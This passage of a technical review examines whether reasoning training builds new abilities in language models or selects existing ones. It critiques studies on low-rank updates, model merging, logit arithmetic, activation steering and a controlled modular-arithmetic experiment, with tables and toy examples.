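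Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Schulman, which found that LoRA could match full reinforcement learning even at rank 1, but they give no accuracy figures from it. Their own experiments used ranks of 8, 32 and 64 for 200 training steps. Ordinary LoRA trained stably, while PiSSA, a variant that starts with each matrix's strongest directions, gave no clear benefit and often collapsed at higher learning rates. They say only that a low-rank change is sufficient "at least in the short run".

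If the rank-1 result holds widely, a very simple change to each matrix is enough to produce the gains from reinforcement learning. Ordinary training may still make more complex changes, and the combined effect of simple changes may not be simple. In Qwen3-8B, for example, rank-1 changes to the 252 attention and feed-forward matrices could interact across 36 layers.

The "low-rank" in the title of *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* describes a method for estimating the curvature of the loss, using 16 random probes per layer. The method does not measure the rank of the weight difference, so its results do not show whether the change from reasoning training is low-rank. One step of its derivation assumes that reasoning training spreads its changes over many directions. Its best 1.5-billion-weight mix averaged 48.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 47.3%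 for the thinking model, with 60% fewer tokens.

### Reasoning and instruction following as separate directions

*RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the directions of two weight differences, from a base model to a thinking model and from the same base to an instruct model. For each matrix, Huang and colleagues took the 16 strongest output directions of each difference and measured how closely the two sets lined up, using an average cosine that is 1 if the sets span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was below 0.1 almost everywhere in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. They take this as a sign that reasoning and instruction following barely interfere with each other.

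Chance alone would give scores about this low. For two random sets of k directions in a space with n dimensions, the expected score is roughly

0.85 √(k / n)

With k = 16, this is 0.08 for n = 2,000 and 0.05 for n = 4,000.

The two smaller comparisons also lack a common base, because their thinking models descend from Qwen2.5-Math and their instruct models from the ordinary Qwen2.5. Altaf found cosines of only 0.20 to 0.60 between Qwen2.5's specialist models, including the 1.5-billion-weight Math model, and their bases. At 1.5 billion weights, then, at least one of the two differences must include a large amount of earlier mathematical training. The 14-billion-weight pair shares a base and gave similarly low scores.

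Orthogonal changes can still interfere with each other. Suppose one change adds 0.1 to the top-left weight of a 2 × 2 matrix and another adds 0.1 to the top-right weight. Their cosine is 0, but for the input (1, 1) each raises the first output by 0.1. Huang and colleagues prove a more general version. In practice, adding the instruct difference directly to a thinking model left 6.4% of its IFEval replies without the marker that closes the reasoning block.

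Their solution is to remove the part of the instruct difference that acts on the reasoning markers. If h is the input to a matrix at one marker, the projected change is

Δ′ = Δ(I − hhᵀ / ‖h‖²)

where I is the identity matrix. This makes Δ′h equal to zero. For example, if Δ is change D and h is (1, 0), the projection sets the left column to zero and keeps the right. The result no longer affects the input (1, 0) but still acts on (0, 1). With many markers, the method removes every direction that their inputs span. Huang and colleagues collected those inputs from 150 reasoning examples. They then scaled what remained in each module, using 365 instruction examples to estimate how strongly its attention connected the reply to the instructions.

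Every IFEval reply from the resulting model had the closing marker. The table gives other results, in percent, for the pair with 7 billion weights.

| Benchmark | Instruct | Thinking | Direct addition | RAIN-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 70.4 | 55.5 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| Average of four instruction tests | 52.9 | 44.1 | 46.0 | 48.1 |
| Mathematics | 47.3 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 68.8 |
| GPQA | 29.8 | 44.4 | 42.9 | 54.5 |

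RAIN-Merging recovered a little under half of the gap in instruction following. The instruction examples came from IFEval, so the IFEval score may be too high, but scores on the other three instruction tests also improved. The average on reasoning and general tests was 55.6% with the projection and 52.4% without it.

The gain in mathematics is surprising because the added weights came from a model that is much worse at mathematics. Huang and colleagues had a language model grade the replies on a scale from 0 to 5. On the 2025 AIME, the coherence of the reasoning stayed at 4.50, while the agreement between the reasoning and the final answer rose from 3.60 to 4.10. The pattern was the same on GPQA. The merged model may just have been better at reporting the answer it had already reached. Its reasoning ability survived the merge, which could have happened whether reasoning training had activated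 that ability or built it.

### Does a small change mean that nothing new was built?

Small changes in weights often have large effects, so a sparse or low-rank update doesn't show that the base model already had the ability. In one of Altaf's tests, a random update as large as the real one barely changed the effective rank of the weights but cut accuracy on GSM8K from 60% to 5%. Shenfeld and colleagues studied how much a small image classifier forgot during further training. Three measures of the size of the weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the change in the model's output probabilities on the new task explained 96%.

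A large, dense change is no better as evidence for new structure, since merely reordering a network's neurons can alter nearly every weight.

The amount of information in the training signal is better evidence for the selection account. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per reply, so a run with a million replies gets at most 125 kilobytes from its rewards. That is far too little to teach a large body of new knowledge, but it could be enough to teach a new way of combining existing computations. Distillation isn't limited to one bit per reply, because the model learns from every token of the teacher's traces.

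Two tiny networks show why the size of a weight change can't distinguish between the accounts. Both learn to output the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. The first network is a case of selection, as in the earlier toy model. It already computes XOR internally, and training only raises the gain on that signal from 0 to 1.

The second network has two hidden neurons and the output

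y = h₁ + ch₂, where h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

With c = 0, the network only counts how many inputs are 1. Training lowers c to −1, which changes the output for the inputs (1, 1) from 2 to 0. The network now computes the exclusive or, using a new circuit that combines the two neurons it already had.

In each network, one weight changed by 1, so the two updates have the same norm, sparsity and rank. Telling them apart requires either looking inside the original networks for a signal that already equals the XOR, or trying to produce the behaviour without changing weights, for example by steering activations.

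## Tests that leave the weights unchanged

A successful graft changes many of the host model's weights, so the new weights may have supplied the skill. Freezing the weights rules out that explanation. If a frozen model solves harder problems after small adjustments to its outputs or internal activations, it did not need new weights to do so. In the main experiments, however, the adjustments come from a trained thinking model running alongside the frozen one, so interpreting the results requires knowing how much of the reasoning the frozen model does itself.

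### Adding a small model's scores to a large one

The scores that a language model gives to candidates for the next token are called logits. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, change these scores with a method they call ThinkLogit:

ℓ = ℓ_large + α(ℓ_thinking − ℓ_base)

Here ℓ_large is the scores of a large frozen model. The other two terms are the scores of a small model after and before reasoning training, and α, normally 1, scales their difference. The formula resembles a graft but adds a difference in outputs instead of weights, so the models must share a vocabulary but can have different shapes.

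Suppose the large model gives "So" a score of 3 and "Wait" a score of 1. If these are the only candidates, "Wait" has a 12% chance. If reasoning training lowered the small model's score for "So" by 1 and raised its score for "Wait" by 3, adding those changes to the large model's scores gives 2 and 4, and the chance of "Wait" rises to 88%.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-32B as the frozen model and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has about one twentieth as many weights, as the small guide. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over eight replies per problem. The last column gives results for a 32B model that DeepSeek trained by distillation.

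| Benchmark | Frozen model | Guide alone | ThinkLogit | With retrained guide | Distilled 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 21.7 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 57.2 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 44.7 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9 | 28.9 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.3 | 36.2 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 75.4 |

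ThinkLogit raised the frozen model's average from 35.0% to 42.5%, a relative gain of 21.5%. This closed 30% of the gap to the distilled model. The team capped replies at 8,192 tokens, which probably held back the distilled model most, so the gap may be wider without the cap.

Zhang and colleagues retrained the guide with DPO on 10,000 pairs of replies to mathematics problems, with the correct reply in each pair marked as preferred. In some pairs the large model was right and the guide was wrong, and in the rest it was the other way round. This raised the average to 43.5%, although the score on programming fell. Training on only one kind of pair gave at most 57.2% on AMC, below the original guide's 62.2%.

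### How much of the reasoning comes from the guide?

If the large model gave exactly the same scores as the small base model, the two sets of scores would cancel at α = 1, and ThinkLogit's output would be that of the small thinking model. ThinkLogit can therefore improve on the frozen large model even when that model contributes nothing, so a gain does not show that the frozen model had a hidden ability.

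The combination also has to beat the guide alone, and on AIME 2025 it barely did, scoring 19.2% against 18.8%. Taking the better of the two models on each of the six benchmarks would give an average of 37.5%, five points below ThinkLogit's. Some of that margin comes from science and programming, where the large model is much stronger than the guide. A plausible explanation is that the large model supplies knowledge and the guide supplies habits such as checking a result, which would fit the selection account.

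A guide with seven billion weights instead of 1.5 billion helped much more, raising the score on AIME 2024 from 22.5% to 35.8%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the method transfers the guide's "specific reasoning capabilities", not just a style. But the more ability the guide transfers, the less the experiment shows about ability already in the large model. They don't report the larger guide's own scores in this comparison, so it is unclear whether the combination beat the guide alone.

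A guide trained by reinforcement learning on only one or two problems gives a better test, because it can't have learned much new mathematics. The guide alone scored 13.3% and 7.1% on the two AIME tests, below the large model. Together they scored 17.5% and 11.2%, higher than either scored alone. This favours selection, but the gain of 2.9 points over the large model is less than one problem in 30.

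Longer replies alone do not explain the gains. In the paper's first version, Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" to lengthen the large model's replies. On AIME 2025, the replies grew from 1,103 to 8,003 tokens, but accuracy fell from 8.3% to 7.1%.

The large model was also sensitive to how the team applied the guidance. Half-strength guidance lowered its AMC score from 57.2% without guidance to 36.6%. Guidance from the first token caused repetition, so the team started it only after the first 100 tokens. These results don't fit the idea that the model already has the complete skill and needs only a slight push, although a half-changed reply format could also have caused the drop in score.

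ThinkLogit also worked across model families, by matching each token in one vocabulary to the most similarly spelled token in the other. The Qwen guide raised the MATH-500 scores of large Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models, with EXAONE gaining 25.9 points. Weight grafts do not easily work across families. To help show how much the large models contributed, it would be useful to list the problems that each combination solved but neither of its models could solve alone, even with many attempts.

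### A base model steered by a thinking model

Venhoff and colleagues intervene on a model's internal activations instead of its outputs. They add steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that encourage a behaviour. In their hybrid model, a frozen base model generates the replies, and a thinking model determines which vector to apply and when.

To find the behaviours, they recorded a thinking model's activations on 430,122 sentences of its own reasoning. They sorted the sentences into categories with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation with a few features from a fixed list. They kept the list very short, and 10 to 20 categories described the reasoning fairly well. For each category, they then trained a vector to add to the base model's activations, which made the base model more likely to produce the thinking model's next words.

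As the hybrid generates text, the autoencoder assigns a category to the thinking model's activations on the text so far. The hybrid adds that category's vector at selected positions where the two models' outputs differ, and another small network sets the vector's strength. The base model then produces the next token.

Venhoff and colleagues measure success as the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

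recovery = (hybrid − base) / (thinking − base)

In the 2026 revision of the paper, the four pairs with thinking models trained only by reinforcement learning recovered an average of 76% across three mathematics benchmarks, with steering on about 5% to 12% of tokens. The four distilled pairs averaged only about 8%, although the hybrid steered more of their tokens. Three of the nine pairs share the base model Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them the easiest to compare:

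| Thinking model | GSM8K, base | Hybrid | Thinking | MATH500, base | Hybrid | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (reinforcement learning) | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distillation) | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| QwQ-32B (both) | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation also changes the mechanisms. Style could explain part of the difference. A model trained by reinforcement learning learns from its own replies, so its text probably stays close to what the base model would write. A distilled model imitates DeepSeek-R1, and a few vectors may not be enough to make the base model write in that unfamiliar style. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge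 that the low recovery could be due to a weakness in how they found the vectors.

The October 2025 version reported different results for distilled models. It tested four of them and QwQ-32B, and reported recovery of up to 91%. The pair built on Llama-3.1-8B recovered 56.1% of the gap on GSM8K in that version, but −3.4% in the revision. The method changed between versions. In *Reproducibility Report for ‘Base Models Know How to Reason’*, an unfinished attempt to repeat the work, Nasvytis (2025) writes that the earlier hybrid tried several continuations at each token and checked how much probability the thinking model assigned to them. This check gives the thinking model some control over the reply's content as well as its timing.

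The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, also scored differently on GSM8K, with 92.6% in the October version and about 69.5% in the revision. Over 20 points of the revised gap between it and the best hybrid may therefore come from prompting, grading or the choice of problems. The hybrid's 95.5% would be a gain of only about three points over the earlier baseline. The 21-point gain on MATH500 may be more meaningful, but a base model given worked examples would be a better baseline there too. The revision also limited replies to 2,048 tokens, so it did not test the very long reasoning that many AIME problems need.

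### Who decides when to steer?

In the hybrid, the thinking model determines when the base model checks its work or tries another approach, and this timing matters. The team ran controls on two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, where the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500.

| Change to the hybrid | Recovery, 1.5B pair and 32B pair |
|---|---|
| Vector from a randomly chosen category | 20% to 28% across the two pairs |
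| Random vectors of the same size | −28% and −13% |
| Random vectors and random categories | −8% and −1% |
| Steering at random positions | −8% and 28% |

The random-vector control shows that the gains depend on particular directions in the base model's activations. A rough count suggests that steering so few tokens could still carry enough information to produce correct answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that it cannot. In a reply of 1,000 tokens, choosing 120 positions to steer and one of 15 vectors at each could convey about 1,000 bits, while an AIME answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, needs about 10. Sparse steering therefore doesn't rule out that the thinking model passed answers to the base model, though the count doesn't show that it did.

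A more likely problem is that writing "wait" after a mistake but not after a correct step requires noticing the mistake. If only the thinking model can do that, the hybrid shows that the base model can carry out a correction once prompted, but not whether reasoning training created the ability to detect errors. One could test this by replacing the thinking model with a simple classifier that reads only the base model's activations. If recovery stayed high, the base model would already contain the information needed to time the corrections.

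Ward, Lin and colleagues, in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a case between the two accounts. They used a base model's activations to calculate a steering vector for backtracking. The vector made the reasoning model trained from that base backtrack, but not the base itself. Apparently, the base already had a representation related to backtracking, and training connected it to the behaviour. This is compatible with the hybrid results. Venhoff and colleagues trained their vectors to change the base model's output, so they could have found directions that a calculation from its activations misses.

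### Training only the nudge

Adding the same vector at every token has the same effect as changing a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output. Bias-only training freezes the rest of the network and learns one such vector for each layer. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers and activations of 1,536 numbers, so this method trains 43,008 numbers, or about 0.003% of the model. The trained model does not need a thinking model when it answers.

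The October version of the hybrid included one general bias vector, which Venhoff and colleagues trained on random stretches of reasoning to capture features such as first-person writing. None of the controls above uses a constant vector alone, so they don't show how much a general change of style would achieve without good timing.

A rank-1 adapter adds the timing. For an input x, it changes a matrix's output from Wx to

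Wx + b(a · x)

Here b acts as a steering vector, and the single number a · x sets its strength for each input. Venhoff and colleagues cite work by Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) in which rank-1 adapters recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance. The adapted model must control the timing of the steering itself, which avoids the hybrid's main weakness, but the adapter slightly changes the weights.

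Changing a bias can create a new computation, as changing one weight did in the earlier exclusive-or example. Take a network with the output

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ + b)

where each input is 0 or 1. With b = 0, the output is minus the number of inputs that equal 1, and with b = −1 it is the exclusive or. Even if bias-only training matched full training, then, the base might not already have performed the finished computation.

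### Controlling what the model knew beforehand

In all these experiments, nobody knows exactly what the base model learned in pre-training. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) address this problem by teaching a model known strategies for an artificial task and then applying reinforcement learning. The weights do change here, but the researchers can see whether an untaught strategy appears.

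The task is arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap around after 10, with scrambled symbols for digits. In an evaluation problem, the model applies a list of operations to a known number. In an inversion problem, it gets the result and must find the starting number. A forward strategy works through the operations in order, while a backward strategy undoes them starting with the last. Either can solve both types of problem, but the forward strategy suits evaluation and the backward one suits inversion.

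Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked solutions with two to five steps. Each copy was trained on only forward solutions, only backward solutions or an even mixture. They then applied GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. The table gives accuracy on new problems with six to nine steps.

| Strategies taught | Problem type | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
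|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

At first, the model that knew both strategies chose between them at random. Within about 40 steps of reinforcement learning, it was using forward solutions for evaluation and backward ones for inversion. When 90% of the training problems were evaluations, the share of forward solutions rose to match. Reinforcement learning might likewise make a behaviour that the model already had, such as backtracking, more common because the training problems reward it.

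The strategies themselves also improved. After supervised training, the backward-only model solved nearly all inversion problems with two to five steps, but only 38.9% of those with six to nine. Small independent errors at each step could not cause such a steep drop, because a model that solved 99% of problems averaging 3.5 steps would still solve about 98% at 7.5 steps. The model evidently learned to extend the strategy through reinforcement learning on longer problems, not through practice on short ones.

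Accuracy rose through better selection and through improvement in the strategies themselves. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call selection the largest source of improvement, but the two effects multiply, so its share depends on which is counted first. Results from the single-strategy models suggest that perfect selection alone would have raised the mixed model's overall accuracy from 47% to about 68%, and better strategies would then account for the remaining 28 points of the rise to 95.7%. If the strategies had improved first while the choice stayed random, accuracy would have reached only about 54%, and selection would account for the other 41 points.

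Neither the forward-only model nor the backward-only model learned to work in the other direction. Each scored about 11% on the type of problem that did not suit it, close to the 9% expected from guessing among 11 answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does sometimes, and lucky guesses contain almost nothing useful to strengthen.

The same issue affects a second experiment, in which the answer to one problem became part of the next. Models that had seen chains of two problems in supervised training learned to solve chains of three to five. Models that had seen only single problems did not improve, even though they had the separate skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with a 2025 paper by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills. Starting reinforcement learning with chains of two might have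 given the models early successes to build on.

The experiment also did not fully control for prior knowledge. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct may already have known how to undo arithmetic operations, and 20 training passes through solutions in a single format could have suppressed that knowledge. The reinforcement learning lasted only 500 to 1,000 steps and penalized moving far from the supervised model, which discourages exploration. Krishnamurthy and colleagues leave open whether longer training on harder problems can produce new strategies.
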